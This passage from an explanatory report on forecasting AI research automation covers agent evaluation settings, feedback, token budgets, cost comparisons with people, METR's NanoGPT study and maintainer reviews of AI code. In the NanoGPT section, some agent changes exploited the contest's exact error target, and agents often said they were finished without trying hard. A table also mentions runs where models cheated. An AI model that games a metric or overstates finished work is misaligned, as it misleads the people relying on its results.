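Each model ran each task five times under each of two conditions and could submit up to 999 answers per run. Without feedback, the model was told only that each answer had been saved. With feedback, it was told whether each answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, which gives partial credit, how many points it had scored), and the run ended at the first correct answer. Token budgets ranged from 5 million to 30 million per run, far above the usual defaults. To let models use these budgets, the software replaced the early part of long runs with a summary. A separate model stopped runs that kept submitting the same answer.

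In both conditions, McFadyen and colleagues counted a pass-or-fail task as solved if any submission was correct. The agent without feedback didn't know which of its answers was right, but the evaluators gave it credit as if someone had picked the right one. The main results therefore measure what agents lose when they cannot see their score, but don't account for the user's problem of choosing between answers.

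The table gives the average gain across models, in percentage points. The resubmission columns compare the first answer with everything submitted by the end of the run. The last column compares one long run with ten shorter runs that together use the same number of tokens.

| Benchmark | Resubmitting without feedback | Resubmitting with feedback | Larger token budget | Ten short runs instead of one long run |
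|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | 9.3 | 25.2 | 11.9 (64,000 to 5 million) | 18.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 0.3 (16 to 30 million) | 2.8 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 0.3 (16,000 to 10 million) | 28.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 1.3 (7.3 to 10 million) | 6.3 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 11.7 (1 to 10 million) | 2.8 |

Feedback made a statistically significant difference to eventual success on only two benchmarks, HLE and SWE-Bench Pro. On SWE-Bench Pro, the difference was about three points, and it was smaller for newer models. An agent working on software can run its code and write its own tests, so it probably learns little from an official verdict that it could not have found out itself. On HLE, the models had no tools, and learning that an answer was wrong gave them a reason to try another.

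Feedback seems to help mainly by keeping agents going. Without it, 92 to 100% of runs on every benchmark except Terminal-Bench ended because the model was repeating itself. Among runs that succeeded, feedback did not reliably reduce the number of submissions, and on HLE and SWE-Bench Pro, runs with feedback took slightly more. On Terminal-Bench, though, agents with feedback made 90% of their total gain by the fifth submission, compared with the 14th for agents without it.

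McFadyen and colleagues studied the selection problem in a secondary analysis of the runs without feedback. They credited only the first or only the last submission, which is closer to what a real user would get. Solve rates fell on most benchmarks, most of all on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. They did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct fix kept it. A small pilot suggested that having a language model choose between the answers could recover much of the loss on some benchmarks.

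These results suggest that the feedback gap is fairly small for well-specified coding, at least while the agent can still run its code. They are much weaker evidence about the AI 2027 milestone, because it removes the clear specification as well as the tests, whereas on SWE-Bench Pro someone had already decided what a correct fix had to do.

The comparison between long and short runs is relevant to the best-of-k records behind the RE-Bench curve. Ten short runs beat one long run on average on all five benchmarks, but on three of them only when the total token budget was large. The advantage appeared at about 23,000 tokens on HealthBench and 219,000 on HLE, compared with 5 to 10 million on Terminal-Bench, 9 to 10 million on FrontierMath and 23 to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro. On tasks that involve building something, starting over seems to become more useful than continuing only after a long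 run.

The HealthBench figure of 28 points is probably too high, because ten runs give a task ten chances to pass through a grading error. A task passed if its score exceeded the median of 0.38, and the grading model's errors had a standard deviation of about 0.24. McFadyen and colleagues argue that errors in both directions cancel out over many submissions, which is true of an average but not of a task's chance of passing at least once in ten runs. They also found that errors clustered on particular questions, which reduces the number of independent chances. HLE doesn't have this problem, because the same grading model accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers there. At that rate, even ten independent attempts would add at most half a percentage point.

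On every benchmark, newer models gained less from splitting the budget across several runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long run, and Opus 4.6 also did worse on Terminal-Bench. If the same is true of RE-Bench, best-of-k raised the scores of late-2024 agents more than it raises those of recent ones. A trend line through best-of-k scores would then understate how fast single attempts have improved, and the number of months that Lifland and Jurkovic add for losing best-of-k would be shrinking. The evidence is thin, with six models per benchmark and only 12 FrontierMath problems.

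Larger token budgets helped more on some benchmarks than on others. The published limits for the two software benchmarks were already generous, so raising them added about a point or less. FrontierMath and HLE gained about 12 points each, although the gains varied widely between models. McFadyen and colleagues also used earlier AISI data on two cybersecurity tests in which the agents always had feedback. On a set of 71 hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens.

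Newer models improved mostly by solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably, while their token savings were less consistent. A low fixed budget can therefore hide progress between generations as well as lower individual scores. AISI's summary of the work, *More compute, more capability*, adds that raising the budget caps changes how fast frontier models appear to improve.

### Work that is cheap to check

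AISI's agents worked on tasks with known answers and moderate length. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes a broader claim about feedback. Greenblatt estimates that the best public models of March 2026 had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years on software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify and need no new ideas. He assumes that the total budget, including experiments, is roughly what a person would cost. His central guess is that this horizon is about 20 times the one on METR's suite. He had previously expected a factor of four, and he now finds one well above 100 plausible. He thinks the horizon is much shorter at 90% reliability.

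In the mechanism he proposes, the agent writes a set of tests or a benchmark for the project, runs its program against them, fixes what fails, and repeats. It can make poor decisions because the tests will expose most of them later. Several agents can write tests independently, or improve them over time, so that one bad test doesn't ruin the project. Checks that are easy to run also help companies during training, because companies can use them to reward correct work automatically.

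Greenblatt divides tasks into those the agent can check for itself, those a company can grade but the agent cannot, and those that are hard for anyone to check. He thinks performance drops much more between the first group and the second than between the second and the third. On his account, then, scoring feedback matters most, meaning whether the agent can learn how well it is doing while it can still change the work.

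His evidence comes from his own trials and other people's demonstrations, such as a C compiler (a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run) that Claude wrote almost entirely on its own. He gave a system of agents two software projects that he estimated would take people 3 to 30 years. After one or two hours of written guidance from him and some reminders, the agents produced what he estimated to be 3 to 12 months of useful work, with low code quality. He does not identify the projects.

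The same system did much worse on an AI R&D task, even though that task was also easy to check. The task was to improve something that people had already optimised well, and Greenblatt tentatively estimates that the agents made as much progress as a strong professional would in between a few days and a little over a week. They were bad at finding ideas, choosing between them and deciding how long to spend on each. A reliable score lets an agent keep the best of what it has tried, but the agent still has to think of something better to try. The agents spent most of their time on small adjustments, similar to the parameter tuning that FutureSearch described on RE-Bench.

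Checks that are easy to run also make a project easy to divide. A series of newcomers could reimplement a large program in stints of a few days or less, each picking a failing test, looking up how the original behaved and fixing the difference. An agent that completes a year-long project this way has not necessarily shown that it could follow a year-long plan. This matters for AI 2027, where Lifland and Jurkovic expect agents to learn from long projects how to manage without feedback.

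Greenblatt thinks that little current AI R&D meets his conditions. The exceptions include writing a fast version of an experiment from a precise specification, building straightforward internal tools, and testing prompts against a good, cheap benchmark. RE-Bench's task of writing a fast GPU program also belongs in this group. Most machine learning research at AI companies either requires expensive experiments to check or takes judgement to design and interpret. For example, speeding up a full-scale training run doesn't meet the conditions because expensive experiments are needed to confirm that the change is correct and efficient. For tasks picked at random from inside AI companies, he estimates a time horizon two or three times shorter than on METR's suite.

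Converting Greenblatt's factors to months allows a rough comparison with the feedback gap. He puts the doubling time of METR's 50% horizon in 2025 at about 3.5 months, so a factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, or 15 months of progress. If METR's suite represents the second of his groups, and the step from the first to the second is more than half of the whole distance, then the whole distance is between 15 and 30 months. The 27 months implied by Lifland's first two steps falls within this range. The range is probably an overestimate for feedback alone, because Greenblatt thinks part of the difference comes from other features of METR's tasks, including that many of the unsolved ones are not typical software engineering.

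After this comparison, the main uncertainty is how much to allow for skills gained on long projects. Lifland's median allowance reduces the 15 to 30 months to between three and seven months, while without it FutureSearch's 18 months looks reasonable. Greenblatt's experience is evidence against a large allowance. He estimates that agents can already do month-long projects that have good checks, but poor judgement is still the biggest obstacle when he tries to automate small safety research projects. He thinks judgement is improving substantially more slowly than agents' general abilities. His system can complete straightforward research projects that would take a person between a day and a few weeks, though it often compensates for poor judgement by doing extra low-value work.

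In its *Research Update* (2025), METR had raised the related possibility that automatic scoring may overstate how useful agents are in practice. That could help explain why developers in METR's trial worked more slowly with AI tools, even though many of their tasks were about an hour long, which was roughly Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon.

Greenblatt still nearly doubled his probability of full AI R&D automation by the end of 2028, from about 15% to a little under 30%. Results on checkable work had exceeded his expectations, which he took as evidence about capabilities in general. He also thinks very strong performance on such work could speed up research even if people still supply the ideas. The range of work that agents can check may also grow. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* suggests that a task's apparent unverifiability today may reflect the current strengths and weaknesses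 of models as much as the task itself. In that case, some of the feedback gap would close as models became better judges of their own work, without anyone writing new tests.

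## Compute budgets and cost comparisons with people

Sixteen attempts at a task cost about 16 times as much as one, so a best-of-k score depends partly on how much the evaluators were willing to spend. Cost matters to forecasters because companies will hand over research work to agents only at a price they can accept. A score that cost $50 to produce is therefore stronger evidence that they will do so soon than the same score produced for $5,000.

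### Four budget rules

Evaluators limit spending in four main ways:

- Fixed cap: every agent gets the same number of tokens, dollars or hours.
- Spending until scores level off: the evaluators raise the limit until more money barely helps.
- Human-cost parity: an agent may spend what a person would cost to reach the same result.
- No limit: the developer spends whatever it takes and reports the best result.

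In its review of capability metrics, METR compares agents and people by plotting their scores against spending. The scores below are invented, but they follow the pattern METR considers typical today, with agents scoring higher at small budgets and people scoring higher at large ones.

| Spending | $100 | $1,000 | $3,000 | $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Agent B | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
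| Person | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.20 |

With a cap of $100, agent A scores highest and the person lowest. If the evaluators spend until scores level off, A stays near 0.4 and B reaches 0.70. A person who did $1,000 worth of work then scores above A but below B, which spent three times as much. Under human-cost parity, B's score of 0.60 for $1,000 counts because a person would need to spend more to match it, but its 0.70 for $3,000 doesn't count because a person could reach that score for less. With no limit on anyone, the person easily scores highest.

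Accounting for cost can also change how real agents rank. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), an evaluation of agents on long AI R&D tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 has the highest best-of-three score, 0.790, at an average model cost of $89.90 per task. GPT-5.5 scored 0.772 at $16.50. Five runs of GPT-5.5 would cost less than one run of Opus 4.7, so the small difference in score is of little help in deciding which agent a company should buy.

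Forecasts use results obtained under several of these rules. Kwa and colleagues set token limits that they considered high enough for success rates to level off, and the time-horizon trend comes from those runs. The RE-Bench curve in AI 2027 is based on both a fixed cap of 16 hours and human-cost parity. Evaluators sometimes choose a tight cap deliberately. METR quotes a post in which AISI says it kept a cap of 2.5 million tokens because agents otherwise succeeded too often for it to calculate a time horizon.

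Agents given a high limit may not use all of it. In a July 2026 study of agents that speed up model training, METR had to prompt its agents to continue because they often said they were finished without having tried very hard. Agents may also work differently if they know the budget in advance, just as a person plans differently for a week than for a day, so a score taken partway through a long run may understate what the agent would have achieved with a smaller budget from the start.

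### The cost-and-speed gap

Lifland and Jurkovic use a different starting budget in each of their two models. In the model with explicit gaps, agents cost as much as people when they reach the cost-and-speed gap. The other model extends METR's time-horizon trend, which is based on agents that Lifland and Jurkovic estimate, from one of METR's charts, were already about 30 times cheaper than people at the median and perhaps 5 to 10 times cheaper on average. They add a human-cost parity condition to this model, but note that it would not change METR's results because METR did not spend that much.

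Lifland's median of 6.9 months for the full gap depends on how quickly prices fall. The estimate requires a 30-fold reduction from human cost. Epoch AI found that the price of a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, with a median of 50. On RE-Bench, the cost of the same performance fell about tenfold in four months between two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though Lifland discounts that as unusually fast. A 30-fold reduction takes about 18 months if prices fall tenfold a year, and a little over four months if they fall 10,000-fold a year. He widens this range to an 80% interval of 1 to 48 months, whose geometric mean is 6.9.

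He counts speed as largely part of the same problem, because an agent that becomes cheaper by using fewer tokens, at the same cost per second, also finishes sooner by the same factor. FutureSearch was less sure. The cost reduction alone would take about ten months at 50-fold a year. If speed had to improve separately, the combined 900-fold improvement would take about three years at tenfold a year. FutureSearch's figure of 13.5 months is much closer to the optimistic ten months.

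Jurkovic expects the first systems with the necessary skills to need a 10- to 100-fold price reduction before they cost less than an engineer. His examples mostly suggest that prices fall tenfold a year, so the reduction would take one to two years, which doesn't fit well with his median estimate of six months. He allows that developers may never let running costs get that high, in which case the first such systems could be cheap from the start.

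For the time-horizon model, Lifland and Jurkovic cut the 6.9 months to 4, with an interval of 0.5 to 30, because METR's agents have a head start. A rough check is possible if prices fall at a steady percentage rate:

months left = 6.9 × ln(factor still needed) / ln(30)

The adjustment is 3.6 months for an agent that is already 5 times cheaper and needs another factor of 6, and 2.2 months for one that is already 10 times cheaper and needs another factor of 3. Four months is therefore slightly cautious.

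A company can use the difference between an agent's cost and a person's only once, though. It can keep the agent cheap and count the savings towards the 30-fold requirement, or spend up to human cost to get better work. A forecaster who subtracts months for the low price and also moves the date earlier because agents could have spent more would count the same money twice. Lifland doesn't expect the extra spending to achieve much with current agents. He guesses that an agent with a 40% success rate within human cost and speed would reach only 45 to 50% if it could take ten times as long.

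### Larger tasks and higher spending

The head start would disappear if agents were getting more expensive relative to people. Bills for running agents have grown, but in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Greenblatt argues that this could have two very different causes.

Greenblatt uses the term "inference scaling" only for gains that come from spending a larger share of human cost. Suppose an agent spends $3 on a task for which a person would charge $100, and a year later a better agent spends $30 on a task for which a person would charge $1,000. The later agent spends ten times as much but still costs 3% of what the person does, and cost would not prevent the next agent from doing a $10,000 task for $300. If the later agent had instead spent $30 on the original $100 task, its share of human cost would have risen to 30%, and another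 tenfold increase would make it more expensive than the person.

Greenblatt expects an agent's costs to rise in proportion to task length up to some point, as a person's do, and much faster beyond it. Better models mainly move that point to longer tasks. Where work is easy to check, he thinks there may be a long stretch in which eight times the compute doubles the time horizon. On that guess, an agent at 3% of human cost could roughly triple its horizon if its budget rose to match the human cost. That would be useful, but a company could do it only once. Greenblatt illustrates his argument with made-up data. He suspects, but does not show, that most of the progress in 2025 came without a rise in agents' cost relative to human cost, with exceptions such as the systems that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

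An analyst later tested that suspicion using METR's public run data. The analyst estimated the cost of each run from its token count and the model's price per token, then divided it by the human cost of the task. For each model, the analyst found the median cost ratio among successful runs on tasks 0.79 to 1.29 times as long as the model's 50% time horizon. The median showed no upward trend across successive models. For recent frontier models it was about 3%, which agrees with the 30-fold difference that Lifland and Jurkovic had read off METR's chart.

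The analyst also checked whether the trend was driven by much more expensive successes on the longest tasks, and found that the cost ratio among successful runs fell as tasks got longer. Agents complete few long tasks, and those few may be unusually cheap, so this probably doesn't mean that agents are more efficient at long tasks.

The last test imposed a spending limit. For tasks of length t, the analyst calculated

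P(success within the limit) = P(success) × P(cost is within the limit, given success)

with a separate logistic curve for each factor, and looked for the longest t at which the product was still at least 50%. With limits from a quarter down to 1/32 of human cost, this affordable horizon was somewhat shorter, but it doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, about as fast as without a limit. The strictest limits excluded some models altogether, so those trends rest on fewer points.

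The costs are approximate. METR's data give only the total number of tokens per run, so the analyst assumed an equal split between cheap input and expensive output, and used the prices of related models where the original price was missing. METR also used different scaffolds for different models. These problems could hide a trend only if they grew or shrank steadily over time. A more serious limitation of the 3% figure is that it counts only successful runs. A user whose agent succeeds half the time also pays for the failures, which doubles the cost per success if failed runs cost the same, and someone has to find out which runs failed. Counting failures raised the ratio noticeably for OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview, o1 and o3, but changed it little for most others.

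### Ord's opposite conclusion

The philosopher Toby Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025) used METR data to argue that agents were becoming more expensive per hour of human-equivalent work. Ord calculates hourly cost by dividing the cost of a task at the model's 50% horizon by the length of that horizon. Dividing the result by a person's hourly wage gives essentially the cost ratio, so the disagreement is about measurement.

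METR had told Ord that he could not answer his question from its total spending, because its staff let agents run until performance stopped improving, and sometimes far longer. So he used a METR chart of the time horizon each model reached at each level of spending. On each curve he marked a "sweet spot", where the hourly cost is lowest, and a "saturation point", where another 10% of spending adds only 1% to the horizon.

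At the task lengths where they were most cost-effective, the agents cost from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3, compared with about $120 for a human software engineer. They cost far more near the limits of their performance. GPT-5 rose from about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks to $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord called this moderate evidence that part of METR's trend came from unsustainable spending, in which case practical use would fall increasingly behind the published horizons.

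He was cautious about the OpenAI figures because METR had estimated those models' prices from o1, an expensive model. He also had few models and did not calculate trend lines.

The analyst who found the 3% ratio identifies a more basic problem, which is that dividing the spending limit on METR's chart by a model's 50% horizon assigns the cost of a long task to a short one. The limit applies to each task, and most runs finish well below it. The horizon also depends on the model's successes on tasks several times longer than the horizon, because those successes pull the fitted curve upwards. GPT-5 succeeded on tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, but its fitted horizon reached that range only when the limit exceeded $10, because it needed the extra money for tasks of four hours or more. In the analyst's own reconstruction, dividing the limit by the horizon inflated hourly costs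 by a factor of 9 to 64.

The objection is strong. Ord's figures better represent the spending limit a user would need to get a model's full published horizon than the price of a typical task. A company that set its limit at the median price of a success would still lose part of that horizon. But the affordable-horizon test measures that loss directly, and the doubling time barely changes. The better evidence therefore suggests that rising costs on METR's tasks have mostly reflected larger tasks. A forecast that extends METR's trend thus relies on budgets that were tight compared with human-cost parity and did not loosen much with each new model. Both analyses counted the cost of tokens but left out the cost of the hardware on which agents run experiments.

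### The NanoGPT experiment

METR's July 2026 study expresses the costs of tokens, experiments and labour in dollars. Its measure, the expenditure horizon, is the budget at which an agent and a person improve a result equally, with the agent improving it more at smaller budgets. If s_A(x) and s_H(x) are the improvements that the agent and the person make with x dollars, the horizon is the largest x for which s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x).

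The measure assumes that agents run out of ideas sooner than people do. METR compares research to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the lower branches picks those apples cheaply, but running it again doesn't get the higher ones. If agents could eventually achieve everything that people can, the curves might never cross, which would leave the horizon undefined.

METR applied the measure to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of prediction error as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. Volunteers had already cut the time to under two minutes.

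To estimate the cost of human work, METR interviewed two prolific contributors. They estimated that six of their improvements took 142 hours in total and made training 9.8% faster, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the hours behind every recent improvement from the code and discussions. Its estimates were too low for the six improvements the contributors had described, so METR scaled its estimates up, which gave about 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

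METR considers this figure highly uncertain and probably too low, because it leaves out the research papers that contributors drew on and much of their thinking time. One contributor estimated that he spent about 500 hours on background thinking and conversation over a year. Spread over his 18 records, that adds about 28 hours to each, more than the average of 24 hours that the six improvements in the interviews took.

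The agents started from record 78, a training time of 85.56 seconds set in March 2026. METR made six runs with six models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, and allowed about $10,000 and five days per run. Each agent had continuous access to 32 H100s and could score its solutions without limit. These settings were generous compared with those of the contest's human contributors, who commonly worked on a single GPU until the final test.

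All six runs appeared to make progress, but training times vary from run to run, so a lucky timing can be recorded as a new best score. METR took every solution reported as an improvement, along with the three best from each $500 of spending, and retested each more than 40 times. The gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared, while Opus 4.8 kept an improvement of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%. METR's summary gives expenditure horizons of $0 to $3,000 after more than $10,000 of spending, though its detailed results put the highest at $3,300.

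The contest's maintainer then reviewed the main changes from the two best agents and judged about 70% of them good enough to merge into the project. Those changes would deliver about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's, leaving gains of roughly 0.9% and 0.5%. Some of the rejected changes exploited the contest's exact error target, for example by freezing part of the model once its error was within 0.001 of the target. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's redesign of the code that feeds data to the GPUs, but described the work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 had tried about 650 variants.

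The horizons depend heavily on the price of human work, as METR's alternative assumptions show.

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8's expenditure horizon | GPT-5.5's expenditure horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The two agents even change order in the first row. With only one run per model, the difference between them could be due to chance.

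METR also thinks its harness, the software through which agents ran experiments, was inefficient. Experiments made up about 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, probably because the agents had so many GPUs available. METR expects that a better harness would make each gain much cheaper but would not change the expenditure horizons dramatically.

METR's figures support this. If agents become four times cheaper, their curve crosses the human line at the same score as if people became four times more expensive, but at a quarter of the budget. With human work still at $2,500 per 1%, Opus 4.8's horizon would therefore be a quarter of the $14,400 in the table's bottom row, or $3,600, compared with $3,300 now. Lower prices hardly help because the agent has almost stopped improving at that budget. The conclusion is less secure if human work costs only $1,000 per 1%, since agents that were 2.5 times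 cheaper would then raise Opus 4.8's horizon from $120 to $1,320.

Other features of the test could bias the result in either direction. Record 78 included some improvements by AI, which left less for the agents to find, but METR also can't rule out that developers trained their models on this contest. It discarded earlier runs from a much older record because the models seemed to have memorized later solutions, but found no such memorization of the records after 78. The study also tested agents working alone, so it doesn't measure how much faster a person with an agent would be. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* (2026) notes that the study did not include Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, so the low horizons describe models that were no longer the strongest when the study appeared.

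### When experiments cost more than tokens

On NanoGPT, leaving out the cost of experiments would have reversed one of the comparisons. A $10,000 agent run that gains 1.5% costs well over twice the $3,750 that METR would estimate for the same gain from people. The tokens alone cost $1,000 to $3,000, so a forecaster who compared only token costs with labour costs would conclude that the agent was cheaper.

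METR left GPU costs out of the human curve, but this matters little here. The two contributors each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs for all 25 of their records. If the six improvements they described are typical, that is $150 to $200 per 1% improvement, less than a tenth of the labour cost. The two best agents spent about 20 to 60 times as much on GPUs per 1%, assuming they used their full budgets. One contributor told METR that ideas were the bottleneck, not compute. The agents made up for weaker ideas by running more experiments.

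When agents and people need the same experiments, including the cost of those experiments brings their total costs closer relative to each other. Suppose a task takes $100 of labour or $3 of tokens, and either way requires $100 of GPU time. The agent costs 3% as much as the person without the experiments and 51.5% as much with them. Experiments also limit the savings from cheaper tokens. If they make up 70 to 90% of an agent's costs, a 30-fold fall in token prices reduces the total by only 10 to 29%.

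The same problem affects speed. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that worked on the design of AI models for about ten weeks. Roughly 90% of that time was spent on training or waiting for GPUs, and the project used about 2,400 GPU-hours. An agent 30 times faster at everything else would still have taken about nine weeks.

Some AI research has a different cost structure. *AgentTime* (2026) tested whether agents can control how long they work, using about $86,000 worth of model access and only $7,000 of rented hardware. For work like that, counting only tokens and labour leaves out little of the cost. The share of cost that goes to experiments has to be estimated for each kind of project, and the average cost ratio on METR's mostly software-based tasks is a poor guide to it.

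AI 2027's definition of a superhuman coder covers the compute needed to run the agents but does not set a budget for their experiments. Lifland and Jurkovic account for experiments separately, when they estimate how much agents speed up research. They guess that agents at RE-Bench saturation might make many researchers 50% more productive, but that limited compute would mean algorithmic progress speeds up by only about 15%. Leaving experiments out of the cost-and-speed gap therefore has little effect on when a superhuman coder arrives by their definition. It matters much more for a forecast that treats the coder's arrival as the date when research itself becomes cheap and fast.

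The largest projects could be harder still for agents that rely on trial and error. A NanoGPT experiment takes less than two minutes of training, so running 650 variants is practical. METR notes that the value of a new pretraining method for frontier models may not become clear until a company has spent millions of dollars on compute. At that price, an agent would have to choose its experiments about as well as a person does, even if its tokens cost very little.

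## The settings inside time-horizon milestones

METR's time-horizon suite also includes the RE-Bench tasks, but forecasts that start from the time horizon rely on different settings, most clearly for the number of attempts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's best-of-k score on RE-Bench looked close to the median person's eight-hour result. But when Kwa and colleagues counted each of the model's runs separately, on the full benchmark, only 4% reached the pass mark, which was based on human scores. OpenAI's o3 reached it in 40% of runs.

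A forecast based on the time horizon therefore needs no deduction for best-of-k, but METR's other measurement conditions bias the result in both directions.

### How METR measures a horizon

Each run has a token limit, which was two million in early 2025. Most models stopped improving well before they reached it. Successful runs typically cost a small fraction of human wages, so a company could afford to spend much more per run, and AISI's hacking results suggest that the extra spending would help on some tasks.

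Most models in the original study ran in a basic scaffold with Python, a command line and a simple way of shortening the conversation when it grew too long. Kwa and colleagues used a more elaborate scaffold for o1, which struggled with tools. The model wrote a plan, proposed three commands that followed it and three that ignored it, and rated all six. The scaffold ran the command with the highest rating. The researchers spent two to three weeks of engineering time adapting their setup to o1, and another two to three weeks adapting it to the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They changed little for the other models, and consider their results a reasonable lower bound. According to its tracker, METR now uses a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold for each model.

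METR has some evidence on how much the evaluation software affects time horizons. When it moved to new infrastructure in January 2026, it ran five models on the old tasks under both systems. o3's horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Between GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 5.0 times under the old system and 5.5 times under the new one. These shifts are all well within the margins of error, and METR attributes most of the change in its published horizons to the new tasks and random variation.

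The tasks are tidier than most research. Their instructions range from a sentence or two to a few paragraphs, and METR had a person complete each task to confirm it was possible. A program scores the results. No task involves working with or against other autonomous agents, and the environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it. Few tasks require the agent to ration a scarce resource, and few penalise a single mistake heavily.

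The table sorts these conditions from the point of view of someone forecasting automated research.

| METR's condition | Type of setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Success averaged over six to eight separate runs | Neutral | A user who can't tell which run is best gets the average |
| Runs with cheating count as failures | Neutral while cheating is rare | The rule matters more as models cheat more often |
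| A program scores the result | Generous | Tasks must have a checkable answer, and style or maintainability may not count |
| Self-contained tasks with clear instructions | Generous | Real projects depend on earlier decisions and unwritten knowledge |
| Few scarce resources or costly mistakes | Generous | Large training runs are expensive to repeat |
| Spending far below human cost | Tight | A company could pay for more work on each task |
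| Mostly general-purpose scaffolds | Tight | A company could adapt its tools to its own projects |
| No conversation with a person during the task | Tight | An engineer can answer questions and ask for changes |

The sorting says nothing about sizes. METR has measured some of the generous conditions, and the results suggest that they matter a great deal.

### Whose hours the horizon counts

Giving people and agents the same instructions makes the comparison fair, but it also makes the people slower. Kwa and colleagues had contractors work on several real issues from one of METR's own code repositories, and they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The agents performed roughly as the contractors' times would predict, and much worse than the maintainers' times would suggest. If the contractors' slowdown held generally, a two-hour horizon would correspond to work that a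 maintainer finishes in 7 to 24 minutes.

One issue required adding simple comments to ten Python files. Maintainers took less than five minutes and a contractor took 93 minutes. The agents failed every one of about 30 runs. The sample is tiny, and familiarity with a codebase probably matters less on long projects, where a newcomer has time to learn.

Another feature of the human times instead understates the agents' horizons. METR measures a task's length only from successful attempts, and fewer than half of the attempts on many of the longer tasks succeeded. Leaving out the failures makes those tasks look shorter than they are. The long end of the scale also depends heavily on judgement, because METR has measured human times for only five of the revised suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

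### Messier tasks

To see how much the tidiness matters, Kwa and colleagues checked their longer tasks for 16 features that they expected to make real work harder. They gave each task one point per feature, such as coming from a real problem, depending on a resource that can run out, or allowing mistakes that can't be undone. The average task scored 3.2 and none scored above 8. They estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

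They then compared the success rate on each task with the rate predicted from its length alone. Each additional point lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points.

The time-horizon formula can roughly convert that drop into hours. At the 50% mark, the success rate changes by β/4 for each unit of log time. With β at 0.9, a drop of 8.1 percentage points equals 0.36 units, which makes the horizon about 1.4 times shorter. Going from the average task to a research paper, with a messiness score of 9 to 15, would then shorten the horizon by a factor of roughly 8 to 70. This range is only illustrative, because it extends a straight line far beyond the messiest task in the suite, and writing a paper involves much more than coding.

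The effect may be overstated even within the suite. Kwa and colleagues chose the features partly because they expected current models to struggle with them, so the list could fit those models' weaknesses too closely.

However, progress was not slower on messier tasks. On tasks of under an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the tidier and the messier half. This suggests that messiness is a constant handicap, which matters much less for a distant milestone than slower growth would. But the evidence comes from models up to o3 and from tasks that are all tidier than writing a paper.

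### People reviewing work that passed its tests

Work that nobody would use can also pass automatic scoring. METR (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The projects' maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours to resolve each issue. The agent could not see the grading tests, and its work passed them 38% of the time, in line with its time horizon of about an hour.

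METR staff then read 15 of its solutions, one per task, and judged none ready to merge into the project. The four that had passed the tests all lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The staff estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair each of the four, about a third of the average time the maintainers had spent on the original issues. So the agent had often done useful work, but the automatic scoring counted unfinished solutions as finished.

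In a larger study by METR (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) written by five AI models. Of these, 265 had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each one.

They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the AI approval rates by 0.68, so that 100% means "as good as the accepted human work". On that scale, the approval rate was 24 percentage points below the automatic pass rate. Roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the difference was 35 points, so its size depends considerably on a small sample of human work, but the conclusion that tests are more lenient than maintainers holds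 either way.

Some of the review's settings were generous to the agents and others were tight. The maintainers ignored missing tests, one of the most common problems in the earlier study. But the agents had to submit their work without feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a change after review. Many of the rejections concerned code quality, and METR expects that better prompting could fix many of these problems. The 24 points therefore measure how much a single submission made without feedback falls short, and an agent that could respond to comments might do much better.

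For a forecast, it matters more whether the difference is growing. Approval rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at release, the gap in growth rates fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. This estimate is too uncertain to justify forecasting a slower trend.

### Why the 80% horizon is shorter

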